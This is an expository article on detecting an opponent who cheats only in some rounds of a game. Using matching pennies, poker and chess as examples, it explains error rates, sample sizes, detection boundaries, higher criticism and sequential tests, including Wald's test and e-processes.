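# Detecting an opponent who cheats only some of the time

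## The game, the ways to cheat and what the learner must decide

Detecting intermittent cheating is a problem in game theory and statistics. Two players, an opponent and a learner, play many rounds. The opponent may manipulate the outcomes of some rounds but not others, and sometimes loses. The learner must decide whether the opponent is cheating. An honest opponent also wins often, so the learner cannot decide from a single round and must use the full list of wins and losses.

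The learner judges whether a record is suspicious by comparing it with the *honest law*, the probability distribution of recorded outcomes when nobody cheats. In chess or poker, the honest law depends on the players' skill, which the learner may not know. In matching pennies, a much simpler game, the learner can fix the honest law exactly.

### Matching pennies with a private coin

Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then both reveal their pennies at the same time. The learner wins the opponent's penny if the sides match, and the opponent wins the learner's if they differ.

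Suppose the learner picks a side by tossing a fair coin out of the opponent's sight, and the opponent plays heads with probability q. The learner wins when both show heads, which has probability q/2, or when both show tails, which has probability (1 − q)/2. The learner's total chance of winning is therefore 1/2, whatever q is. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, use the payoffs to show that once one player mixes heads and tails equally, the other's expected gain is zero whether they play heads or tails.

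A statistical test needs the distribution of the whole record, not just the fact that the game is a draw on average. The learner's private coin provides that distribution. An honest opponent may study every earlier round and use any strategy, however complex, but the next toss is still fair and hidden. The learner therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning each round, whatever happened before, and the record of wins and losses has the same distribution as a series of independent fair coin tosses. This means the learner knows the distribution of the record under honest play without knowing anything about the opponent.

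### Three ways to cheat

The opponent can *see the learner's move first*. In matching pennies, this lets the opponent decide the round by showing the opposite side from the learner's to win, or the same side to lose on purpose.

Peeking is weaker in games where the hidden information does not determine the result. Metzner and Zwillinger (2020), in *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection*, study a toy poker game with three cards, one dealt to each player and one left face down. Their cheat looks at the face-down card and so knows who holds the better hand, but cannot change the cards. Under fair and optimal play, with antes of one dollar, the first player expects to lose 1/18 of a dollar per hand. If the first player peeks in every hand, and the second player knows it and adapts, the first player expects to gain 1/9. If the second player peeks instead, the first player's expected loss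 grows to 1/9. Metzner and Zwillinger also let the players peek in only some hands, with any probability from 0 to 1.

The opponent can instead *alter a random draw*. Metzner and Zwillinger mention, but do not analyse, a card player who arranges the deck so that the six possible deals are no longer equally likely. In matching pennies, the opponent could swap the learner's coin for one that lands heads 55% of the time and then always play tails, so the learner would win 45% of the rounds.

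Finally, the opponent can *misreport the result*. This requires that the opponent keeps the score, or that the learner never sees the opponent's penny and has to rely on the opponent's report. It is the hardest case because the learner's evidence then comes from the opponent.

A *forced round* is a round whose outcome the opponent has fixed by cheating, in either player's favour. The *cheating rate*, written ε, is the share of rounds that the opponent forces. If every forced round goes against the learner, and the opponent picks those rounds at random, the learner wins none of the forced rounds and half of the rest:

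probability that the learner wins = ε · 0 + (1 − ε) · 1/2 = (1 − ε)/2.

A cheating rate of 10% thus lowers the learner's win probability from 0.50 to 0.45. This is the same figure that the weighted coin produced, and for the same reason: a coin that lands heads 55% of the time behaves like a fair coin that somebody turns to heads in one toss out of ten. The wins and losses look alike under both methods. (The learner could tell them apart by counting the heads on the learner's own coin, which is one reason to record the moves as well as the results.)

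Forced wins offset forced losses. If the opponent forces a share a of the rounds against the learner and a share b in the learner's favour, the learner wins with probability 1/2 − (a − b)/2. This probability depends only on the difference between a and b, so an opponent with a = b can force many rounds without changing the learner's win rate.

### False alarms, misses and two measures of distance

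The learner can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is declaring an honest opponent a cheater, and its probability is α. A *miss* is failing to declare a cheater, and its probability is β. Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent who is either honest, in which case the learner wins each round with probability 0.50, or a cheater who holds that probability to 0.45. The learner accuses the opponent if the number of wins is at or below a cutoff, which the learner must choose.

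| The learner accuses at | False alarm (α) | Miss (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 wins or fewer | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 45 wins or fewer | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 47 wins or fewer | 0.31 | 0.31 |

None of these rules works well. The strict rule rarely accuses an honest opponent, but it misses three cheaters in four. The lenient rule wrongly accuses almost a third of honest opponents and misses almost a third of cheaters. With the number of rounds fixed, the learner can lower one error rate only by raising the other.

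A more complex statistic would not improve on the number of wins here. The *likelihood ratio* of a record is its probability under cheating divided by its probability under honest play. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) presents the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no other test can have lower rates of both errors than a rule that accuses whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold. For a record with w wins in n rounds, the ratio is 0.9^w · 1.1^(n − w). It falls as w rises, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the number of wins. The number of wins is enough because the cheater in the example forces rounds at random and at a constant rate. If a cheater follows a pattern, the order of wins and losses is also evidence, and the number of wins doesn't capture it.

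The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single round, that event is "the learner loses", which has probability 0.55 under cheating and 0.50 under honest play, so the distance is 0.05. Tulsiani shows that the smallest achievable value of α + β equals 1 minus this distance. After one round that is 0.95, compared with 1 for a learner who ignores the data. Equivalently, if a referee picked one of the two opponents by a fair coin toss and showed the learner one round, the learner's best guess would be right with probability 1/2 plus half the distance, a rule stated in *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for Estimating H-Index in Sublinear Time* (2022). With a distance of 0.05, that probability is 52.5%.

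Total variation does not add up over rounds. It can never exceed 1, and over the 100 rounds of the table it comes to about 0.38, not 100 × 0.05. For counting rounds the learner needs a quantity that does add up, and this is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler): the average evidence per round, in log-likelihood units, for the true distribution against another. For a true distribution P and a rival Q,

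KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The natural logarithm makes the unit the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

In the example, each loss adds ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.0953 nats to the evidence for cheating, and each win subtracts 0.1054 nats. Against a cheater, the learner loses 55% of the rounds, so the evidence grows by an average of 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.0050 nats per round. After a hundred rounds, the average total is 0.5 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 1.65 to 1 in favour of cheating. The standard deviation over those rounds is about 1 nat, twice the average, so the total still depends more on luck than on the cheating.

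The order of P and Q matters in general, but here the difference is too small to matter to the learner. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) works out both directions for a fair coin and a slightly biased one, and with the numbers here they come to 0.00501 and 0.00503.

For two coins with win probabilities p and q, the total variation distance is |p − q| and the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)², an inequality that *Testing for Repeated Motifs and Hierarchical Structure in Stochastic Blockmodels* (2025) gives as a tool for its proofs. With 0.45 and 0.50 the bound is 0.0050, which is almost exact. Near a fair coin, the evidence per round grows with the square of the cheating rate, at roughly ε²/2, so an opponent who cheats half as often provides about a quarter as much evidence per round.

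### Whether, who, and in which rounds

"Is the opponent cheating?" can stand for three different questions, and a good answer to one may be no answer to the others.

**Whether anyone cheats.** The error rates above refer to this question. The learner compares the record with the honest law and asks whether chance could reasonably account for the gap. The comparison does not identify who cheated or how.

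**Who cheats.** In matching pennies, the learner usually doesn't have to work out who cheated, because a learner who is sure of the coin and of having played by the rules can suspect only the opponent. An outside referee has to consider both players. Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) study the referee's problem in *Identifying the Deviator*. Alice and Bob take turns reporting heads or tails, and each of them should be tossing a fair coin. A marker starts ten steps to the right of the origin on a line and moves one step right for each heads and one step left for each tails. If both players are honest, the marker eventually reaches the origin with probability 1. If it never does, the referee must decide which player is at fault.

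Counting heads may not identify the deviator, who can keep heads and tails in balance. To hold the marker off the origin without producing an obvious surplus of heads, the deviator has to step right when the honest player drifts left, and left when the honest player drifts right. The marker therefore stays unnaturally close to the origin. An honest toss increases the square of the marker's position by 1 on average, so the deviator's moves must be shrinking it. A referee can identify the deviator by adding up the changes in the square separately for each player, with suitable weights. Alon and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the right player with probability 1 if only one of them deviates.

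They also prove a general version. Suppose k honest players would reach an agreed target with probability above 1 − η. Then the referee has a rule for assigning blame such that, if one player deviates, the probability that the target is missed and an innocent player is blamed is at most 2√((k − 1)η). This bound is 0.2 for two players with η = 0.01, and zero when η = 0. These results concern infinitely long sequences, so a referee with 500 rounds cannot simply apply them. They also do not show how often the guilty player cheated, or when.

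**In which rounds, or how often.** Suppose the learner is certain that the opponent forces 10% of the rounds, chosen at random and always against the learner. Losses make up 55% of all rounds and forced losses 10%, so the probability that the opponent forced any given lost round is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The learner can therefore have overwhelming evidence that the opponent cheats but only weak evidence that the opponent forced a particular round, which matters if the learner wants a single stake back.

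Estimating how often the opponent cheats is easier than identifying the rounds in which it cheats, but still not easy. If the learner wins 450 rounds out of 1,000, the natural estimate of the cheating rate is ε = 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10, but sampling error leaves a range from about 0.04 to 0.16. The estimate also assumes that the opponent never forces a round in the learner's favour. If the opponent does, the estimate measures only the rate of forced losses minus the rate of forced wins.

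### Why the learner must not be predictable

All of this depends on the learner flipping a coin to choose heads or tails. If the learner picks by feel instead, a skilled opponent can win more than half the rounds without breaking any rule, so the learner no longer has a known baseline for honest play.

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine that did so. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe its workings in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. The machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether it had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether it had repeated or changed its move in between. For each situation it kept a small running count of whether repeating or changing would have won, and it followed that count when doing so had worked recently. When it had lost the last two times in a given situation,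 it played at random. It never saw the other player's move in advance. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* that it won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against human players. Their own program beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

That is 53.3% of the plays. If the humans had assumed that an honest machine wins each play with probability 1/2, and had tested for cheating on that basis, they would have wrongly concluded that the machine was cheating, at a rate of about 6.5%. A fair coin would favour the machine that much in far fewer than one in a billion such series.

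Predictable play can lower a player's win rate by exactly as much as an opponent's cheating. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, show that if a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, the other player has a strategy with an average payoff of at least γ per round, at stakes of one penny. The player with too few random bits then wins at most (1 − γ)/2 of the rounds on average, which is the same formula as for a cheating rate of γ. A learner who tosses the coin in nine rounds out of ten and plays a guessable move in the tenth can end up with a win rate of 0.45 against an entirely honest opponent.

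The strategy in their proof goes through every possible sequence of the player's coin tosses, which no real opponent could do in a long game. Budinich and Fortnow show that, for players with realistic computing power, a much shorter random seed stretched by a good pseudorandom generator works nearly as well, if *one-way functions* (functions easy to compute and hard to invert) exist. So the learner needs moves that the opponent cannot predict, but does not strictly need a physical coin. In a game of skill, even unpredictable moves do not determine what an honest opponent would win, which is one reason some cheating escapes every test.

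## How many rounds it takes to catch a cheater with a fixed cheating rate

A learner who tosses a private coin knows the honest law exactly, and then needs only a long enough record. The required length is easiest to work out for an opponent who forces each round with the same probability ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Write P for the honest law of a single round and Q for the law of a forced round. Every entry in the record is then an independent draw from the *mixture*

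M = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

and the learner has to tell n draws from M apart from n draws from P. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, study this problem for general P and Q. One of their examples is disease surveillance, where an outbreak at first touches only a small part of the population. In matching pennies with forced losses, P gives wins and losses equal probability, and Q gives a loss every time.

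### Counting wins

Against an honest opponent, the learner wins n/2 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Cheating lowers the average by nε/2 and hardly changes the standard deviation. In a long record the number of wins closely follows a normal distribution, and a normal quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time. To hold false alarms to 5%, the learner therefore puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations below n/2. To hold misses to 5% as well, the learner needs the cheater's average to lie another 1.645 standard deviations below the cutoff. The two averages must be 3.29 standard deviations apart:

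nε/2 = 3.29 · √n/2, which gives n = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε².

For ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1,080 rounds. It expects to win 540 of them against an honest opponent and 486 against the cheater, and it accuses if it wins 512 or fewer. The earlier example, where every cutoff did badly, had 100 rounds, less than a tenth of that number.

The number of rounds needed grows slowly as the allowed error rates shrink. A learner who accepts only one false alarm in a million, with misses still at 5%, needs 40.9/ε² rounds, less than four times as many as before.

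The calculation assumes that the learner knows which cheating rate to look for. If the learner plans for 10% and the opponent cheats at 5%, the cheater's average falls almost exactly on the cutoff, and the learner accuses only about half the time. Two learners with separate records of the same opponent would then often disagree. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of tosses needed to keep such disagreements rare. Suppose two learners use the same procedure and the same internal random choices but fresh data, and may disagree with probability at most ρ, whatever the coin's true bias. For small ρ, the number of tosses they need grows at least as fast as 1/(ρε)².

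### Forced rounds that leave proof

Some cheating produces an outcome that honest play never does. A card player who slips in an ace from a sleeve may put two aces of spades on the table in one deal. Suppose every forced round leaves a mark of this kind and the learner accuses at the first one. The learner then never accuses an honest opponent, and misses a cheater only if the opponent happens to force none of the n rounds, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

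n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

| Cheating rate ε | Rounds needed if forced rounds are ordinary losses | Rounds needed if every forced round leaves a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 270 | 14 |
| 0.10 | about 1,080 | 29 |
| 0.05 | about 4,330 | 59 |
| 0.01 | about 108,000 | 299 |

The learner can still catch a cheater who leaves a mark in only some forced rounds. Cai and Wu split the distribution of forced rounds into a part that honest play could also produce and a part that it could not. If a share κ of forced rounds leaves a mark, the learner needs about 3/(κε) rounds. With ε = 0.01 and a mark in one forced round out of ten, that is 2,995 rounds. Waiting for a mark takes fewer rounds than counting losses as long as the opponent leaves one in more than about one forced round in 360.

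### Why the exponent changes from 2 to 1

Over n rounds, cheating at rate ε causes an excess of losses proportional to nε, while random fluctuations in the loss count grow in proportion to √n. A learner who counts losses can detect the excess only when nε is several times √n, so n must be several times 1/ε². If cheating leaves a mark that honest play never produces, the learner needs only about 3/ε rounds, by which point at least one forced round has probably occurred.

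Catching a cheater takes an intermediate number of rounds when the outcome they produce is rare but possible in honest play. In Texas hold'em, a player is dealt two aces once in 221 honest hands on average. Suppose the opponent arranges to receive them in an extra 1% of hands and the learner sees every hand. Over 1,000 hands, an honest player gets 4.5 pairs of aces on average, and the cheater gets about 14.5. A learner who accuses the opponent at nine or more pairs has less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest player and less than a 5% chance of missing the cheater. So 1,000 hands are enough, compared with 299 for an outcome that is impossible in honest play and 108,000 for one that honest play produces half the time.

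More generally, if every forced round produces an outcome that has probability p under honest play, the number of rounds needed to catch the cheater grows like p/ε² when p is much larger than ε, and like 1/ε when p is much smaller. Cheating is therefore harder to detect when the forced outcomes are common in honest play.

### What no test can beat

These sample sizes come from particular tests, and a better test might conceivably need fewer rounds. To see how much fewer, note that any test amounts to a list of records on which the learner accuses. Call the list A. Its probability under honest play is the false-alarm rate, α = Pⁿ(A), where Pⁿ is the honest law of the whole n-round record. The miss rate is β = 1 − Mⁿ(A). Adding the two gives

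α + β = 1 − [Mⁿ(A) − Pⁿ(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Mⁿ),

because the total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference that any list could produce. The proof places no limit on how complicated the test is, so it covers tests that use the order of the results. A learner who tosses coins to reach a verdict is choosing at random among several such lists, so the bound holds for that learner too.

Total variation over a whole record is hard to compute directly, but KL divergence bounds it and adds up over rounds. Pinsker's inequality, which *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* writes out for repeated coin tosses, gives

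TV(Pⁿ, Mⁿ) ≤ √(n · KL(P‖M)/2).

In matching pennies KL(P‖M) is roughly ε²/2, so the distance is at most about ε√n/2. Holding both error rates to 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9, and hence at least 3.24/ε² rounds. If every forced round leaves a mark, KL(P‖M) is −ln(1 − ε), or about ε, and the same steps give at least 1.62/ε rounds. The bound thus reproduces both exponents. (The direction matters here. KL(M‖P) is infinite when cheating can produce an outcome that honest play cannot.)

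The constant 3.24 is well below the counting test's 10.8 because Pinsker's inequality gives a loose lower bound. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test beats counting wins in this game. The bound is especially loose for small error rates, since it never exceeds 4/ε² rounds, however few errors the learner will accept.

A tighter bound uses the *squared Hellinger distance*,

H²(P, M) = Σ (√P(x) − √M(x))²,

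where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Cai and Wu use it because it converts exactly from one round to n: the value for the whole record is 2 − 2(1 − H²/2)ⁿ. It also bounds total variation from above and below. In matching pennies H² is about ε²/4, and the upper bound implies that any test needs at least 6.6/ε² rounds. When every forced round leaves a mark, H² is about ε.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Le Cam with the result that, for any two distributions with Hellinger distance H between them, the number of rounds n needed to bring the total error below 1/10 is within a constant factor of 1/H². In the two examples here, nH² is 2.7 and 3.0, although n differs by a factor of 360 at ε = 0.01.

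The rule works well when the learner wants about equally few errors of both kinds. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* how it can fail otherwise. They compare a coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads with probability ε, which corresponds to cheating that leaves a mark in every forced round. Suppose only one opponent in a thousand cheats, and the learner wants a tenth of the overall error that would come from never accusing anybody. About 2.3/ε rounds are enough, and the number stays the same if only one in a million cheats, because the learner never accuses an honest opponent. If instead only one opponent in a thousand is honest, the learner needs much stronger evidence against cheating before acquitting anyone, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically as honest opponents become rarer.

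An opponent who plans against the test can also use the lower bound to work out how much cheating will go undetected in a record of a given length.

### Rounds with a graded score

Scoring each round can give the learner more information than recording only wins and losses. In chess, for example, the score may measure how closely a move matches a computer's choice, and in poker, how well a bet fits cards that the opponent should not have seen. Suppose the learner scales the scores so that honest rounds follow the standard normal distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and forced rounds have the same spread but a higher average, μ. If μ is 2, a typical forced round looks mildly unusual at most, since one honest round in 44 also scores above 2.

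With μ fixed and ε small, the number of rounds needed still grows as 1/ε². A learner who uses the likelihood ratio needs about 10.8/(ε²(e^(μ²) − 1)) rounds to keep each kind of error at 5%. That is 6.3/ε² for μ = 1 and 0.2/ε² for μ = 2. A learner who averages the scores needs 10.8/(ε²μ²) rounds, or 2.7/ε² for μ = 2, which is more than thirteen times as many. Averaging loses evidence because forced rounds are relatively common among the high scores, but those scores have little effect on an average that includes thousands of ordinary ones.

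An opponent may also force fewer and fewer of the rounds as the game gets longer. To describe this case, statisticians write the cheating rate and the shift as functions of n:

ε = n^(−s) and μ = √(2r ln n).

The exponent s measures how rare forced rounds are. At s = 1/2 the opponent forces about √n of the n rounds, and at s = 1 only one. The number r measures how high forced rounds typically score. The highest of n honest scores is about √(2 ln n), so r = 1 means a typical forced round scores as high as the highest honest one.

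For s below 1/2, ordinary averages can work. Between 1/2 and 1 there is a sharp *detection boundary*:

r\*(s) = s − 1/2, for 1/2 < s ≤ 3/4

r\*(s) = (1 − √(1 − s))², for 3/4 < s < 1.

If r is above r\*(s), the likelihood ratio test's total error α + β tends to 0 as n grows. If r is below r\*(s), the total error of every test tends to 1, which is what the learner would get by ignoring the record. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the boundary to Ingster and, independently, to Jin.

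The two lines of the formula match the two exponents. On the first line, evidence builds up over many rounds, as it does in matching pennies. The total is roughly nε²e^(μ²), which equals n^(1 − 2s + 2r), and it grows with n only if r exceeds s − 1/2. When forced rounds are rarer, that calculation relies on scores so high that no round in the record is likely to reach them. The learner then needs at least one forced round to reach the top of the honest range, where it acts almost like a mark. Each of the n^(1 − s) forced rounds gets that high with probability of about n^(−(1 − √r)²). The learner can therefore expect at least one such score only if (1 − √r)² is less than 1 − s, which rearranges to the second line.

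### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test requires ε and μ, which the learner rarely knows. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, prove that a simpler test that doesn't require ε or μ succeeds everywhere above the boundary.

They start from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a test of the whole collection, which he called *higher criticism*. It measures, in standard deviations, how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. The psychologist's value is −0.43.

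Donoho and Jin apply the idea at every significance level and keep the largest excess. The learner first converts each round's score into a p-value, the probability that an honest round would score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The statistic is

HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value and i runs up to n/2.

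A numerical example shows why it helps to try many levels. Take a million rounds, of which the opponent forces 1,000, with μ = 2. The average of all the scores rises by 2.0 of its standard deviations, which is suggestive but weak. Counting the scores above a threshold does better, depending on the threshold:

| Scores above | Expected in a million honest rounds | Extra scores due to cheating | Excess in standard deviations |
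|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 477 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 157 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The best threshold is well above 2, the value at which forced scores are most common, because honest scores become rare much faster than forced scores at higher values. For very long records and weak shifts (r below 1/4), Donoho and Jin show that the best threshold is twice μ. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated this same case 100 times and found that the statistic's values with and without the shifted scores were well separated.

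A learner who tries many thresholds is more likely to see a large excess by chance, so the cutoff must be higher than for a single threshold. In the 2015 review, Donoho and Jin found the cutoffs by simulation. The cutoff is about 4.75 for 5% false alarms but above 30 for 0.1%, because a single extremely small p-value can determine the maximum. If the learner leaves out p-values below 1/n, the cutoffs drop to about 3.3 and 5.0. These lower cutoffs hardly change between 1,000 and 125,000 rounds.

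*Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) works out the boundary for a restricted range of significance levels. Dropping the largest levels reduces power slightly, but dropping a wide enough range of the smallest ones can make very rare cheating undetectable at any value of r, because the forced rounds are too few to stand out among the honest ones that pass the lower threshold.

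Other ways of combining the rounds do worse over part of the range. A learner who looks only at the highest score needs r above (1 − √(1 − s))² for every s, which is more than necessary when s is below 3/4. Donoho and Jin prove that procedures that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong accusations among the rounds a learner singles out, have the same weakness as using only the highest score. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, fails for every s above 1/2. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) proves that a test related to higher criticism, which measures each excess by its exact probability, also reaches the boundary.

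The result also holds under changes to the model. Cai and Wu let the size of the shift vary between forced rounds, on the scale of √(2 ln n), and find that the boundary depends only on the largest shifts. In the limit, an opponent who usually cheats subtly but regularly cheats blatantly is as detectable as one who always cheats blatantly. They also note that the boundary is the same if half of the forced rounds shift the score up and half shift it down. Counting wins would miss this balanced cheating, but a learner who checks both high and low scores can still detect it.

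This theory's main weakness is that it describes the limit of very long records. Donoho and Jin work through a case just above the boundary, with s = 1/2 and r = 0.05. Even after ten billion rounds, 100,000 of them forced, the expected excess at the best threshold is 2.29 standard deviations, below the maximum of about 2.50 that honest play typically produces. The boundary is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a learner needs in cases close to it.

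### Knowing that the opponent cheats without knowing when

A learner who detects cheating in graded scores often can't say which rounds the opponent forced. Donoho and Jin distinguish the region where the learner can only detect the shifts from an *estimable* region, where the learner can also estimate them individually. A calculation with odds shows roughly where the difference arises. For a round with score x, the odds that the opponent forced it are

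ε/(1 − ε) · e^(μx − μ²/2).

At x = μ, a typical forced score, the odds that a round was forced are about εe^(μ²/2), or n^(r − s). These odds favour cheating only if r exceeds s. The learner can then pick a threshold that most forced rounds pass but comparatively few honest rounds do. When r is below s, the learner can't tell most forced rounds from honest rounds with similar scores, even where it can be nearly certain that some cheating took place.

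The learner may still be able to name a few rounds. If the highest score alone is enough to reveal the cheating, the round with that score is probably a forced one. The formulas give these approximate values for a million rounds:

| Forced rounds in a million | μ at which cheating becomes detectable | μ at which the highest score reveals it | μ at which most forced rounds stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
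| 251 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

In the top row, where μ = 1.7, the odds that the opponent forced a round with a typical forced score are only about 1 to 1,000. Only one in four honest records of a million rounds contains a score as high as 5, but even when a round scores 5, the probability that the opponent forced it is about 20%.

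## Testing round by round while the game goes on

So far the learner has fixed the number of rounds in advance and tested once, at the end. In a running game, the learner would rather accuse as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because every further round against a cheater costs money. But a learner who repeats the 5% test after every round and accuses at the first positive result will accuse far more than 5% of honest opponents.

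### How repeated looks multiply false alarms

Suppose the learner accuses after any round at which an honest opponent would have done at least this well with a probability of 5% or less. No record is suspicious enough before round 5. At round 5 the learner accuses after five straight losses, which happens with 1 honest opponent in 32. The next opportunity comes at round 8, with seven losses, and then at round 11, with nine. Each opportunity catches some honest opponents who escaped the earlier ones:

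| Rounds played | Share of honest opponents accused so far |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 13 | 7.9% |
| 20 | 9.9% |
| 1,080 | about a third |

(The last figure is approximate and the others are exact.) Testing less often only partly reduces false accusations. A learner that tests ten times, at even intervals over 1,080 rounds, still accuses about 17% of honest opponents.

If the learner checks against a fixed cutoff after every round, it will accuse every honest opponent if the game goes on long enough. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an honest opponent's record, measured in standard deviations, eventually passes any fixed cutoff. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem back to William Feller, who noticed it in 1940 in studies of extrasensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling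 to a foregone conclusion". The paper also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which can stop early. The learner updates the likelihood ratio after every round. For a cheating rate of 10%, each loss multiplies the ratio by 1.1 and each win multiplies it by 0.9. The learner accuses when the ratio reaches an upper threshold A, acquits when it falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise plays another round. In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán write the same test as a running sum of log-likelihood ratios.

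The thresholds follow from the error rates. Every record on which the learner accuses is at least A times as probable under cheating as under honest play. Adding up all such records gives 1 − β ≥ Aα, and the same reasoning for acquittals gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. On the logarithmic scale the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94.

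*Wald's identity* then gives the expected number of rounds. If the evidence has the same average in every round, and the learner decides when to stop using only the rounds already played, then

expected total evidence = average evidence per round × expected number of rounds.

Against the cheater, the total ends near +2.94 in 95% of games and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average is 2.65. The total grows by an average of 0.0050 nats per round, so the test takes about 2.65/0.0050 = 530 rounds on average. Against an honest opponent the total falls at almost the same rate, so an acquittal also takes about 530 rounds. The final round usually carries the total slightly past the threshold, which adds at most about 20 rounds.

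The learner thus needs, on average, about half of the 1,080 rounds of the fixed-length test, though about 9% of games last longer than 1,080 rounds. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, credit Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz with proving that no test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average.

A learner who doesn't need to acquit anyone can drop the lower threshold and accuse when the ratio reaches 1/α, or 20. The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the game lasts, and a 10% cheater is certain to be caught eventually, after 598 to 617 rounds on average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that every test with these two properties needs an average of at least ln(1/α)/KL rounds, or 598 here.

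All these figures assume the learner knows the cheating rate before the first round. A learner who prepares for a 10% cheater but meets a 5% cheater accuses only about half the time, as with the fixed-length test, and the two-threshold test then takes about 860 rounds on average. If the opponent cheats 2% of the time, the learner acquits in about six games out of seven.

### An e-process as a bet against honesty

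The likelihood ratio can also be read as a gambler's wealth, which suggests a way to test without knowing the cheating rate. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each round, bets a fraction λ of their current wealth at even odds that the learner will lose. A loss for the learner multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ, and a win multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test.

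If the opponent is honest, the bet is fair because ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. An *e-process* is a running score that is never negative and whose expected value under honest play never exceeds 1, whenever the learner chooses to stop. The learner accuses the opponent when the score reaches 1/α.

*Ville's inequality* states that an honest opponent ever pushes the score that high with probability at most α. To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after n rounds if it hasn't done so by then. Stopping early can't turn a series of fair bets into a profitable one, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. The final wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the gambler reached the target. Hence

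1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/α) · P(the wealth reaches 1/α within n rounds),

and the probability is at most α. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a game without end.

In gambling terms, the result means that the chance of *ever* doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025). The guarantee is slightly conservative because the wealth usually jumps past the target instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves that a learner who commits to a last round can also use a somewhat lower threshold. However, the learner may lose the guarantee by continuing to monitor the game after that round.

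The proof requires only that each bet be fair given everything that has happened so far. In matching pennies the learner's private coin ensures this. The gambler may also change λ from round to round, as long as each choice depends only on earlier rounds.

### Mixing bet sizes when the cheating rate is unknown

Against an opponent who cheats at rate ε, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

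½(1 + ε) ln(1 + λ) + ½(1 − ε) ln(1 − λ)

per round. This is largest at λ = ε, where it equals the KL divergence. For small values it is close to ελ − λ²/2, which turns negative once λ exceeds 2ε. A gambler who stakes more than about twice the cheating rate therefore tends to lose money even against a cheater. The learner who prepared for 10% and met a 5% cheater was at that limit.

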